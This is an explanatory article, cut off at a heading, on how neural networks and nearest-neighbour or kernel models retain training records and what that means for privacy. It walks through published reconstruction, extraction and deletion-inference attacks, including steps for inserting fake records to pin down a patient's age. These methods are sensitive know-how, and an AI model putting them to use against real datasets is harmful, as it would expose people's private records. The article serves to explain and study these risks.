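# How neural networks memorise individual training examples, how this differs from nearest-neighbour methods, and what it means for privacy

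## What a model learns from its training data and what it keeps

Machine learning produces programs, called models, that derive their behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Memorisation occurs when a trained model retains information about particular items in its training data. Some kinds of model store their examples directly. Neural networks, the kind behind chatbots and image generators, store a long list of numbers, and engineers generally want those numbers to capture general patterns and nothing about any one person. But *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) points to language models that had retained phone numbers and addresses from their training text word for word. If the training data came from patients or private messages, privacy depends on how much of it the model retains and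 who can extract it.

### Training and generalisation

A training example (or record) is one item of the data, such as a photograph, a patient's entry or a passage of text. Many examples come with a label, the answer the model should give, such as "cat". A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. Large models have billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on publicly released models, weights "capture what the model has learned".

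The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. The computer runs training examples through the network, compares the answers with the right ones, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the answers are badly wrong. For each weight it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols,

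w ← w − η∇L(w),

where w is the list of weights, L the loss on the training examples, ∇L the list of slopes (one for each weight) and η the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times.

The loss measures only the model's answers on the training examples, so it can fall when a step captures what cats have in common or when a step captures a quirk of one cat photograph. The finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the steps. Every example has influenced the same set of weights, and no weight is reserved for any one example.

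The goal of training is generalisation, which means predicting accurately on inputs outside the training data. The online textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, compares training to revising for an exam with past papers. A student who memorises every old answer gets full marks on the old papers but may be unable to answer a new question. Similarly, a model is overfitting when it does well on its training examples but much worse on new ones. To detect overfitting, developers hold some data back from training and measure the model's error on it, as the textbook describes in *Generalization in Deep Learning*.

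Memorisation differs from overfitting, since a network can predict well on new data and still retain some of its training records. *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), reports evidence that overfitting does not cause memorisation. A good score on held-back data therefore does not guarantee that a model has retained no individual records.

Each layer between the input and the answer turns the data into a new list of numbers, called the input's embedding at that layer. In an image network, the early layers detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Training tends to put the embeddings of similar inputs close together, so two photographs of tabby cats can have neighbouring embeddings even when hardly any of their pixels match.

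### Classifiers, language models and image generators

A classifier takes a detailed input and returns a small output. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on memorisation for lawyers, uses the example of a model trained on pictures of cats and dogs. Given a new picture, the model returns one of two labels, usually with a probability. A hospital model that reads a scan and returns "tumour, 83%" is also a classifier.

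A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "once upon a", a model whose training data included fairy tales will give "time" a high probability. Basic training needs no hand-written labels because the next token in the passage is the right answer. The model therefore gets a lower loss whenever it completes a training passage exactly.

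A text-to-image generator trains on captioned pictures and then produces pictures from descriptions. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a cat in a red and white striped hat, a description that many different pictures would satisfy. Image generators and language models output the same kind of data they were trained on, so they can reproduce a training example in full. A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs can't reproduce a training photograph because it outputs only labels.

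### Explicit storage and implicit memorisation

The nearest-neighbour rule, or k-NN, handles the same classification task by keeping all the training examples and predicting from the k stored examples closest to the new input. Brown and colleagues observe that its "model" is "a description of the dataset". This is explicit storage, because the method needs the training examples and keeps them in readable form. Brown and colleagues also mention the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that keeps a selection of its training points. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, count this openness as an advantage, since a nearest-neighbour system can justify a prediction by showing the examples behind it. Seeing those examples can help a doctor, but the patients whose records are shown may not want them disclosed.

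Brown and colleagues describe memorisation in a neural network as "an implicit, unintended side effect". The file of weights does not store each training record as a row that someone could read, count or delete.

A chatbot's weights could not hold its whole training set, even in compressed form. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model with 8 billion weights, about 32 gigabytes on disk, whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. They also trained small language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store roughly 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for the 8-billion-weight model, it can store about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the size of its training text. That is still enough for a few thousand novels, and a phone number needs only a few bytes. The capacity figure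 limits how much the model can store in total but doesn't show which records it has stored.

The two designs can also be combined. Chen and Shah note that a nearest-neighbour method can measure closeness on features that a neural network has learned, using the network's embeddings to find the stored examples that provide the answer.

### Three meanings of "memorising"

Wei and colleagues found no widely adopted definition of memorisation, and some of the definitions in use contradict one another. Giving three things separate names removes much of the confusion. Label memorisation is when a model gives the right label for a training example only because that example was in the training data. Example memorisation is when a model holds information about the content of a particular example that general patterns would not supply. Reproduction is when a model outputs the example or a close copy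 of it. Cooper and Grimmelmann call this regurgitation, or extraction if the user was trying to cause it.

Label memorisation can happen without example memorisation. Neural networks can fit a training set with randomly assigned labels, as Wei and colleagues recount. Random labels follow no pattern, so beyond lucky guesses the network can only get them right by tying each label to its own example. If the examples are photographs with ten possible labels, each label takes a little over three bits, and the model needs only enough information about each photograph to tell it from the others. A program that stored a short numerical fingerprint of each photograph next to its label would score perfectly on the training set, but nobody could reconstruct the photographs from it.

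A network can memorise training examples without reproducing them in its output. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to sort 500 photographs into animals and vehicles. The network outputs only one number, whose sign gives the class. From the weights alone, they rebuilt noisy but recognisable versions of dozens of the training photographs. Their method relies on a theoretical result that, after long enough training, the weights of such a network come close to a weighted sum of terms, one for each training image near the border between the two classes. They searched for images whose terms would add up to the network's weights.

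Haim and colleagues' experiment is solid evidence that a classifier's weights can contain its training images, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could reliably recover them. The search produced 100,000 candidate images over many runs, and the researchers identified the good ones by comparing them with the real training set, which an attacker would not have. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that without prior knowledge of the data there are infinitely many wrong solutions, some of them arbitrarily far from the true training images.

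A network can even memorise most of a training example before it learns to classify new examples of the same kind. Brown and colleagues generated 500 artificial examples of 1,000 bits each, drawn from 500 kinds, and trained a small network to identify the kind. Many kinds had only one example in the data, called a singleton. About a sixth of the bits marked the kind, and the rest were random and irrelevant to the task. An attacker who knew a singleton's label then tried both values of each bit and kept the one that made the network assign that label a higher probability. After about 750 training updates, the network still misclassified nearly every new example of the singleton kinds, but the attack already recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits, compared with half by guessing.

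*FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying what language models retain, notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising the text verbatim. If a model learns one person's diagnosis this way from a single document, a check for copied sentences would miss the leak.

An output that matches the training data usually means the model memorised the example, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training passage that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic can produce the same 31 digits without having seen them in training. They add that a sufficiently contrived prompt can make a language model output almost any string.

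A model's weights can contain long passages of its training data. In an example from the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI, which Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint, GPT-4 was given the opening of a Times investigation of the taxi trade and continued it for several paragraphs, with some words changed and a few sentences missing. Those paragraphs were not in the prompt, and general knowledge of English or of taxis would not have produced them in nearly the same words, so they came from the weights.

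### Query access and weight access

Whether someone can extract memorised content from a model depends on their access to it. A person with query access can send inputs and see outputs, as any user of an online chatbot does. A person with weight access has the model file itself. Developers decide which kind of access outsiders get when they release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed-weight models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's interface.

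NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses related terms that are easy to misread. Its "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Its "white-box" attacker knows everything, including the training data, and so has no need to extract it. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights and wants to find out what it was trained on is between the two, and NIST calls such cases "gray-box".

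NIST also distinguishes between an attacker's possible goals. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Extraction means getting a generative model to output a training example. Reconstruction means computing the content of training examples from the weights, as Haim and colleagues did, or from the answers to many queries, as Brown and colleagues did.

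A privacy claim means little unless it states what access it assumes. The claim "this classifier cannot reveal its training images" is true of the animal-and-vehicle network in the sense that no query will return a picture, but Haim and colleagues reconstructed some of the training images from the network's weights. Query access also varies. The attack by Brown and colleagues needs the network's probabilities, so it would not work against a service that returned only the most likely label.

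Access to a model's weights generally seems to help an attacker. *SoK* (2025), a review of reconstruction attacks, compared attacks on the real model with the same attacks on a stand-in for it. Attacks on the real model gave better reconstructions, by a wider margin on the harder tasks. Access to the weights also lets an attacker bypass filters, a common defence. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that filters can stop memorised text from reaching users while the text stays inside the system. But those filters run on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

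The difference between having the model file and only being able to query the model is greatest for nearest-neighbour models. Anyone with the file has every training record. A query may return only a label, but if the system also shows the records it used to choose that label, it reveals people's data.

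## How nearest-neighbour and kernel methods store and reveal records

A nearest-neighbour model needs almost no training. The developer stores the labelled examples, chooses a way to measure distance and picks a number k. The rest of the computation happens when a query arrives, which is why *Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (Li, Shin and Paxson, 2015) describes k-NN as lazy learning.

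### The k-NN algorithm

To classify a new input, the program goes through three steps:

1. It measures the distance from the input to every stored example.
2. It picks the k examples with the smallest distances.
3. It returns the most common label among those k.

Suppose a clinic has stored six patients, with age as the only input and a diagnosis as the label. A new patient is 44.

| Stored patient's age | Diagnosis | Distance from 44 |
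|---|---|---|
| 45 | ill | 1 |
| 36 | healthy | 8 |
| 33 | healthy | 11 |
| 30 | healthy | 14 |
| 60 | ill | 16 |
| 64 | ill | 20 |

With k = 1, the program uses only the 45-year-old's record and returns "ill". With k = 3, it also uses the records of the patients aged 36 and 33. Both are labelled "healthy", so the program returns that majority label.

Both models store the same six records, but they return different diagnoses for age 45. The 1-NN model returns the 45-year-old patient's own diagnosis, "ill". The 3-NN model returns "healthy", so it gets one of its training examples wrong.

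Without the 45-year-old's record, 1-NN would also return "healthy" for age 45, because 36 is closer than 60. It gets this label right only because the record is there, so it has memorised the label. For each of the other five patients, 1-NN would return the right diagnosis even without that patient's own record. The file contains all six records in readable form, but the model has memorised only one label in this sense.

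Real systems use many features, and the developer has to decide how much a year of age should count relative to a point of blood pressure, for example. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible. They also describe search methods that save time by not comparing a query with every record in a large collection, though the system must still store the records.

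### Why a rule with no training errors can generalise

A training example is at distance zero from itself, so 1-NN finds it and returns its label, unless the training set contains an identical input with a different label. If the clinic had stored two 45-year-olds, one ill and one healthy, the program would get one of them wrong.

1-NN therefore automatically gets a perfect score on its training data, so that score is not evidence that it will do well or badly on new data. The rule gives a new input the label of the most similar training input, which works well wherever similar inputs tend to have the same label.

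Chen and Shah trace the idea behind nearest-neighbour methods back about a thousand years to the *Book of Optics*, where the medieval scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects. The best-known guarantee came in 1967, when Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the number of training examples grows without limit, the error rate of 1-NN is at most twice the lowest that any rule could achieve.

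The lowest achievable rate is called the Bayes error. It is above zero whenever the input leaves the answer uncertain. Suppose 10% of 50-year-olds are ill and age is all the model has to go on. The best rule calls every 50-year-old healthy and is wrong 10% of the time. With a huge number of records, the nearest neighbour of a new 50-year-old is someone of practically the same age, and 1-NN is wrong whenever the two have different diagnoses. That happens 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. For any probability p of illness,

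error of 1-NN = 2p(1 − p) ≤ 2 × min(p, 1 − p) = 2 × lowest achievable error.

The extra error comes from relying on one person's label, which may be atypical. With k = 3, the error in this example falls to about 12%.

Cover and Hart's 1967 bound assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't determine how well 1-NN will do on a particular set of 500 patients. Chen and Shah cover results for finite data, but these depend on quantities that are hard to estimate in practice, such as the chance that an input falls near the true boundary between classes. The 1967 bound does show that a model which fits every training label can still be useful on new inputs.

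### Support vector machines and kernel predictors

Some methods keep only part of their training data. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. For the six patients, the boundary is at 40.5, halfway between the healthy 36-year-old and the ill 45-year-old. These two patients are the support vectors. The finished model can discard the other four, because removing them would not move the boundary. When the classes overlap, an SVM usually also keeps the examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary. The people whose records stay in the model are therefore often borderline or unusual cases.

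SVMs belong to a larger family called kernel methods. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are (the letter has nothing to do with the k in k-NN). A kernel predictor has the form

f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are training examples and each aᵢ is a number that sets how strongly that example pushes the answer up or down. Some versions add a constant. In a two-class problem, the sign of f(x) gives the class.

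A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/2σ²), which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. In the six-patient example, aᵢ is +1 for the ill and −1 for the healthy. For a query at age 44, a width of 5 years gives a total of 0.99 for the ill patients and 0.39 for the healthy ones, so the answer is "ill". Nearly all of the 0.99 comes from the 45-year-old. With a width of 10 years, the totals are 1.41 for the ill and 1.65 for the healthy, so the answer is "healthy". Widening the kernel had the same effect here as raising k from 1 to 3. Li and colleagues treat k-NN as a kernel method in which the k closest examples count equally and the rest are ignored.

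Training chooses the aᵢ. Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) explain why the formula contains training examples in *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*. By the representer theorem, if training minimises a loss plus a penalty on the size of the function's parameters, the best function can always take the form above. In an SVM, many of the aᵢ are zero, and the model can drop those examples. Kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares, generally needs every example.

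Linear kernels are an important exception, because the sum multiplies out into a single weight for each feature and the developer can then delete the examples. The SVM for the six patients becomes f(x) = (x − 40.5)/4.5, which contains no records. Anyone with this formula can still recover two patients' ages, though. When the classes are cleanly separated, an SVM scales its output so that the support vectors score exactly −1 and +1, and solving for those scores gives ages 36 and 45. With many features, the same equations would show only that the support vectors lie somewhere on the two edges of the gap between the classes.

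### What queries reveal about a k-NN model

Someone with a k-NN model's file can read the records directly, but someone who can only query the model and see labels has to infer them. If an outsider tries every age on the clinic's 1-NN model, the label changes once, from "healthy" to "ill" at 40.5. The outsider learns that a healthy patient and an ill patient have ages averaging 40.5, but not what either age is. The nearest record also changes at 52.5, from the 45-year-old to the 60-year-old, but the outsider can't detect this because both are ill.

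A stored record's Voronoi cell is the set of inputs closer to that record than to any other. Li and colleagues judged that queries alone leak very little. Mapping a cell takes many queries, and its borders only narrow down where the record is. Neighbouring cells with the same label also merge, and a large k makes records even harder to locate.

That judgement depends on records sharing labels. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) analysed the opposite case, where every record has its own label, as in a face-recognition system with one photograph per person. It treated each record as a string of bits. The attacker sends random strings, keeps those that receive the target's label, and takes the most common value at each position.

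Gao and colleagues proved that this vote never favours the wrong value as the number of queries grows. If a string in the target's cell differs from the target at position 7, for example, flipping that bit brings the string one step closer to the target, so it stays in the cell. Each string with the wrong bit can therefore be paired with one that has the right bit, so at least half of the cell agrees with the target at position 7. A position where exactly half agree would reveal nothing, so the proof doesn't guarantee a complete reconstruction. But it shows that hiding the file gives weak protection to a person whose label nobody else shares.

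An attacker can do much more if the system accepts new records as well as queries. Li and colleagues considered hospitals that pool encrypted patient records with a cloud provider so that their doctors can query the combined k-NN model. Any of these hospitals can both add records and send queries.

Suppose one hospital queries the clinic's 1-NN model at age 50 and gets "ill". The hospital doesn't know that the nearest record belongs to a 45-year-old. It adds a fake healthy patient aged 58, 8 years from the query. The answer stays "ill", so the real record must be less than 8 years away. It replaces the fake with one aged 54, and the answer changes to "healthy", so the real record is more than 4 years away. With a fake aged 56, the answer is "ill" again, so the real record is less than 6 years away. If ages are whole numbers, the distance is 5 years and the patient is 45 or 55. Repeating the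 search from age 48 gives a distance of 3 years, and only 45 fits both results.

With d features instead of one, the attacker needs distances from d + 1 query points, and the number of guesses needed to find each distance grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. Deleting the fake records speeds up the search, but Li and colleagues show that the attack also works without deleting them.

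A larger k doesn't prevent the attack. On the 3-NN version of the clinic's model, the attacker adds two fake patients aged 44, one healthy and one ill. Their votes cancel out, so the 45-year-old's diagnosis decides the answer at 44 and the attacker can search as before. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack either, because the attacker uses only the answers the system is meant to give. Li and colleagues concluded that no exact k-NN system can be secure if the same party can both add records and query. This follows from the arithmetic of voting, whatever software the hospitals use. This particular attack doesn't work on a system that accepts no outside data.

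**Deleting records.** Deleting a record can also expose it. If the clinic deletes the 45-year-old's record, the boundary in its 1-NN model moves from 40.5 to 48, halfway between 36 and 60. Someone who queried the model at every age before and after the deletion would see the answers change for ages between 40.5 and 48. The midpoint of that range is about 44, within a year of the deleted patient's age.

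Gao and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten symbols, each with 11,025 black or white pixels. The labels were the 30 languages that the symbols came from, so many symbols shared a label. Their attacker queried a 1-NN model with other symbols before and after one training image was deleted, and kept the symbols whose predicted label changed. The attacker then reconstructed the deleted image by a pixel-by-pixel vote among these symbols. The result was recognisable in 40 of 100 trials. When the researchers fed those 40 reconstructions back into the classifier, 35 got the right label. A similar attack without the deletion produced only one reconstruction that got the right label, and none that were visually meaningful.

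The attacker had to query both before and after the deletion, and only one record changed in between. An operator who removes many records at once, or adds new ones at the same time, would make the changes harder to interpret. But a public service that retrains after each deletion request would come close to the experiment's conditions.

### Reconstructing the data behind a kernel predictor

A k-NN model returns the same label throughout a cell of the input space, so a single answer narrows down the record only a little. A kernel predictor's output usually changes with every small change in the input, so each answer gives an equation whose unknowns are the coefficients and the training examples. An attacker with enough equations can try to solve for them.

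*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) did this with kernel logistic regression, which converts kernel sums like the one above into class probabilities. One of its models recognised handwritten digits and stored 20 training images of 64 pixels each. The images, coefficients and constants came to 1,490 unknown numbers, and the researchers collected 50,000 equations. They started from random noise and adjusted their guesses by gradient descent until the probabilities matched the model's. The guesses turned into recognisable copies of individual stored digits.

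Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a model that stored all 1,257 of its training images, but searched for only 10. The results looked like the average 3 or the average 7 rather than any one person's handwriting, so this attack was a much smaller privacy failure than the recovery of the 20 stored images. In the 20-image attack, they had supplied the true number of stored images, which a real attacker might not know. Guessing too high would hurt the attack less than guessing too low, because surplus images can get a coefficient of zero.

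Barzilai and colleagues turned this approach into a theorem. Their attacker builds a copy of the predictor with n made-up training examples, sends m random queries to the real model, and adjusts the made-up examples and their coefficients to minimise the average squared difference between the two sets of answers. They proved that if

m > n(d + 2),

where d is the number of features, then with probability 1 any copy that matches all the answers contains every one of the real training examples exactly. For the six patients, n = 6 and d = 1, so 19 random ages would be enough.

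The query count reflects the number of unknowns. The n made-up examples each have d features and a coefficient, so there are n(d + 1) numbers to find. The proof uses the extra n queries to allow for kernels with sharp points, such as the Laplace kernel, which resembles the Gaussian but has a peak instead of a rounded top. Barzilai and colleagues first show that a copy that agrees with the real model on that many random queries must agree with it everywhere. They then show that two kernel predictors can agree everywhere only if they use the same examples.

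The theorem requires the kernel to be smooth except at isolated points and "strictly positive definite", a property that stops different sets of examples from producing the same function. The attacker must also know which kernel the model uses and draw the queries from a distribution spread over the input space. The training examples must all be different and have non-zero coefficients, and n must be at least the true number of these examples. In an SVM, only the support vectors have non-zero coefficients, so the attack can recover only those.

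The most demanding condition is that the copy must match the answers exactly. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a copy, and Barzilai and colleagues leave that problem to future work. So the result proves that the answers contain enough information to identify the records, but experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can extract them.

In their main demonstration, Barzilai and colleagues trained kernel regression on 500 photographs of celebrities. Each was a 64 × 64 colour image, or 12,288 numbers, so the theorem calls for more than 6.1 million queries. The experiment used 162,770, but each query returned 40 numbers because the model predicted 40 attributes of each face. That gave the attack about 6.5 million equations for about 6.2 million unknowns.

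The attack recovered 81.2% of the faces with the Laplace kernel and 57.4% with the Gaussian kernel. A face counted as recovered if it and one of the reconstructions were each other's closest match, which is possible even when the reconstruction is blurry. Fewer faces, 57% (Laplace) and 40.4% (Gaussian), also reached the similarity score that Haim and colleagues treated as high quality. When the attack was run on SVMs trained on the faces, only 1.8% (Laplace) and 3.4% (Gaussian) reached that score. On a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was 77% for the Laplace kernel and 4.6% for a kernel that approximates very wide neural networks.

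This attacker had considerable advantages, since it knew the kernel and the number of training images, received precise numerical answers, and could query with other photographs from the same collection. Knowing the number of images mattered little. When Barzilai and colleagues searched for 700 images in a model trained on 500 of the small photographs, they recovered 96.6% of the training images. The precise answers are probably essential, because a service that returned only the most likely label would not supply the equations. But in 2016 Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values with their labels.

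The same distinction matters for Li and colleagues' proposed remedy. To stop attackers from adding fake patients to learn distances, they recommended replacing k-NN with Gaussian kernel density estimation, which adds up the kernel values of all the records in each class and picks the class with the larger total. A fake record then changes the totals by an amount the attacker could already calculate. Barzilai and colleagues later reconstructed all ten training points of a small density estimate of this kind without knowing its width. Their attack needs the totals, however, and Li and colleagues' system returns only the winning class, so the attack does not apply unless a confidence score is added to the output.

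### Auditing and deleting stored records

Explicit storage makes some privacy duties easy. If a patient asks whether a k-NN model holds their record, the operator can look it up. If the patient wants it removed, the operator deletes the row, and the model is then exactly what it would have been without that patient.

Deletion is harder for the other methods. If the clinic removes the 45-year-old from its SVM, the boundary should move to 48, a value that depends on the 60-year-old. The finished SVM may no longer contain the 60-year-old's record, so the clinic has to retrain on the original data without the 45-year-old. In kernel regression, training computes all the coefficients together, and each one depends on every patient's label. Deleting one patient's term would therefore leave traces of that patient in the others. A summary of UK guidance on Mondaq, a legal news site, similarly says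 that an organisation may be able to give people access to data that a model holds by design without changing the model, but that erasing the data may require retraining.

The privacy risk comes from sharing the model. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), names SVMs and k-NN as models that contain raw training data by design. A company that buys such a model gets the personal data in it without having to attack the model, and the ICO tells the provider to treat the sale as a transfer of personal data. A hospital that later deletes a patient's record from its own k-NN model can't delete it from the copies it has sold.

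## How neural networks hold examples, and how far they act like nearest-neighbour rules

Researchers cannot tell which records a network has memorised by inspecting its weights, so they rely on experiments. One method is to compare a network trained on real data with one trained on data that has no patterns to learn.

### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several standard image networks on the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which are divided into ten classes such as ships, birds and horses. They then gave every photograph a random label, so one ship might be labelled "horse" and the next "bird", and trained the networks again with the same settings.

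One network, with about 1.6 million weights, learned all 50,000 training labels, both when they were true and when they were random. On new photographs, it scored 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, the same as guessing, after training on the random ones. Another network learned 95% of the random labels on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a little longer than training on true ones.

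The networks could even fit labels when random noise replaced the photographs, and they started to fit the noise sooner than they did randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier for the network to separate because they differ from each other more than photographs of ships do.

These experiments show that a network can memorise the labels of a whole training set, but not that it memorises the examples themselves. The network only has to tell the photographs apart and store their 50,000 labels, which take about 21 kilobytes, or a tenth of a bit per weight.

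The result undermined a popular explanation of why networks generalise, that training can only reach fairly simple functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, if that were true, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels. Regularisation, which means measures that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, doesn't explain generalisation either. The same network scored 89% on new photographs with two such measures and still scored 86% without them.

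Even when the labels are random, a neural network can do more than memorise which label goes with each example. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that a network trained this way could later learn faster from new photographs, so it must have learned something about how photographs look.

### Whether networks learn patterns first

A network that can memorise every label may not do so when the labels make sense. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real images with training on noise. They took k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) as the standard example of brute-force memorisation.

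If a network simply stored its examples, all of them should be about equally hard to learn. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times from different random starting weights, with one pass through the data each time. With real images, the network got many of the same examples right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. With noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict. Adding training examples also lengthened training much more for noise than for real images, because a new real image often repeats a pattern the network has already learned.

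Researchers also measured how strongly the network's loss depended on each training example. The loss was sensitive to almost every example when the network was trained on noise, but to only some when it was trained on real images. This is consistent with the network learning most images through shared patterns and a minority individually, though sensitivity measures memorisation only indirectly.

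Arpit and colleagues randomised the labels of part of the training set to see what a network learns first. Accuracy on new images peaked while the network still got many training labels wrong, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. So the network learned the general patterns first, then memorised the exceptions.

*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (Gu and Tresp, 2019) explains this order by how the gradient steps combine. Photographs of ships look alike and share a label, so they move the weights in similar directions and the steps add up. When similar photographs have different random labels, the steps partly cancel out. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on random labels made little progress for several passes through the data before they began to fit the labels.

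But networks sometimes memorise their training examples before they learn the general pattern. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on modular division, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Smaller models became accurate on new problems as soon as they had learned the training problems, even when they had enough capacity to memorise them all. Larger models often memorised the training problems first and became accurate on new ones later. The time needed to memorise fell steeply as the models grew, and this delay appeared at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising.

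In language models, memorisation overlaps with the learning of general patterns. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and saved copies from many stages of training. It counted a passage as memorised if the finished model, given the first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Less than a tenth of the way through training, a model with a billion weights correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. Stopping training early would therefore not have produced a fluent model that had memorised nothing.

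### How one odd example leaves a trace

A model with two weights is enough to show how a single record can change the weights permanently. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients and wants to predict +1 for healthy and −1 for ill. The first input, x₁, is 1 for everyone. The second, x₂, is 1 only for people with a rare gene variant. In the training data, the 99 patients without the variant are healthy and the one patient who has it is ill. The model predicts

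w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and both weights start at zero. With a squared-error loss, each record changes the weights by a small multiple of

(label − prediction) × input.

The 99 healthy patients' records quickly raise w₁ to about 1. The model then predicts those patients' labels correctly, so their records stop changing the weights. It also predicts about 1 for the patient with the variant, which is wrong by 2, so her record lowers both weights. Whenever w₁ drops below 1, the other 99 records raise it again, but they don't affect w₂ because none of those patients has the variant. Training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, and the model gives the right label for all 100 patients.

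Without her record, w₂ would have stayed at zero and the model would have classified her as healthy. The model has therefore memorised her label, and the −2 is the trace her record left. Other records cancelled her effect on w₁.

In a large network, a training example usually leaves its trace as small changes across many weights, not in a weight that it alone affects. The trace survives if later training steps on other examples rarely undo those changes.

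Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured how strongly odd examples affect training by giving wrong labels to 10% of the images in a training set. The mislabelled images contributed as much to the gradient as the other 90% combined, so each contributed about ten times as much as a correctly labelled one. While the network was learning the wrong labels, the gradients from the two groups also pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer.

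Eichin and colleagues found both outcomes of the clinic example in language models. When a memorised passage appeared at most five times in the training data, training steps on other text had almost no effect on its memorisation, just as some clinic records left w₂ unchanged. When a memorised passage appeared more often, steps on other text kept weakening its memorisation, so the model needed repeated training on the passage to retain it. The researchers computed these effects from simulated steps on saved copies of the models and left out part of the real training procedure, so the overall picture is probably more reliable than the exact sizes of the effects.

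### Comparing a network with k-NN on its own embeddings

The network's last layer turns an embedding into a prediction. A k-NN rule can use the same embedding by finding the training images with the closest embeddings and taking a vote among their labels. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, tested how often the two methods give the same answer.

They trained three networks on each of three image sets: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the photographs of CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks were a simple one with one hidden layer, a small image network called LeNet, and a 28-layer Wide ResNet. They stored the training images' embeddings from just before the last layer, along with the labels, and used them to classify new images by k-NN with k = 30. For comparison, they also fitted an SVM and a logistic regression to the same embeddings. Logistic regression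 learns weights for each feature and keeps no examples.

Their measure of agreement was

P_SAME = P(k-NN's label = the network's label),

the share of images that get the same label from both, whether or not the label is right.

Agreement rose during training and was higher for deeper networks. For the deepest network it approached 100% on all three sets. k-NN was about as accurate as the network.

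Some of this agreement follows from accuracy alone. Two methods that are each right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of images, while two that are each right 80% of the time can disagree on as many as 40%. Near-total agreement is more informative on a hard task such as CIFAR-100, because it means k-NN usually makes the same mistakes as the network.

#### What changes when the network overfits

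Two methods can choose the same label with different degrees of confidence. Cohen and colleagues therefore also compared probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that k-NN gives to class i and qᵢ is the network's. If 27 of the 30 neighbours are cats and 3 are dogs, k-NN gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A network that gives the same probabilities has a divergence of zero, and one that gives 0.5 to each has a divergence of 0.37.

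When the Wide ResNet trained on true labels, the divergence between k-NN and the network followed the same trend on training images and on new ones. With random labels, this held only until the network got every training label right. After that, the divergence fell towards zero on the training images, but rose and then levelled off on the new ones.

Cohen and colleagues then made the network overfit real labels by training it on only part of the data and switching off regularisation. The two trends separated again, when training accuracy reached 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100. The effect was milder than with random labels, since the divergence on new images rose only slightly for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The SVM and logistic regression separated from the network less consistently than k-NN did.

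They also ran k-NN on the embeddings from each layer of the trained Wide ResNet. With true labels, accuracy improved gradually from layer to layer, but with random labels, k-NN could recover the training labels only from the last few layers.

#### Why agreement is a sign of generalisation

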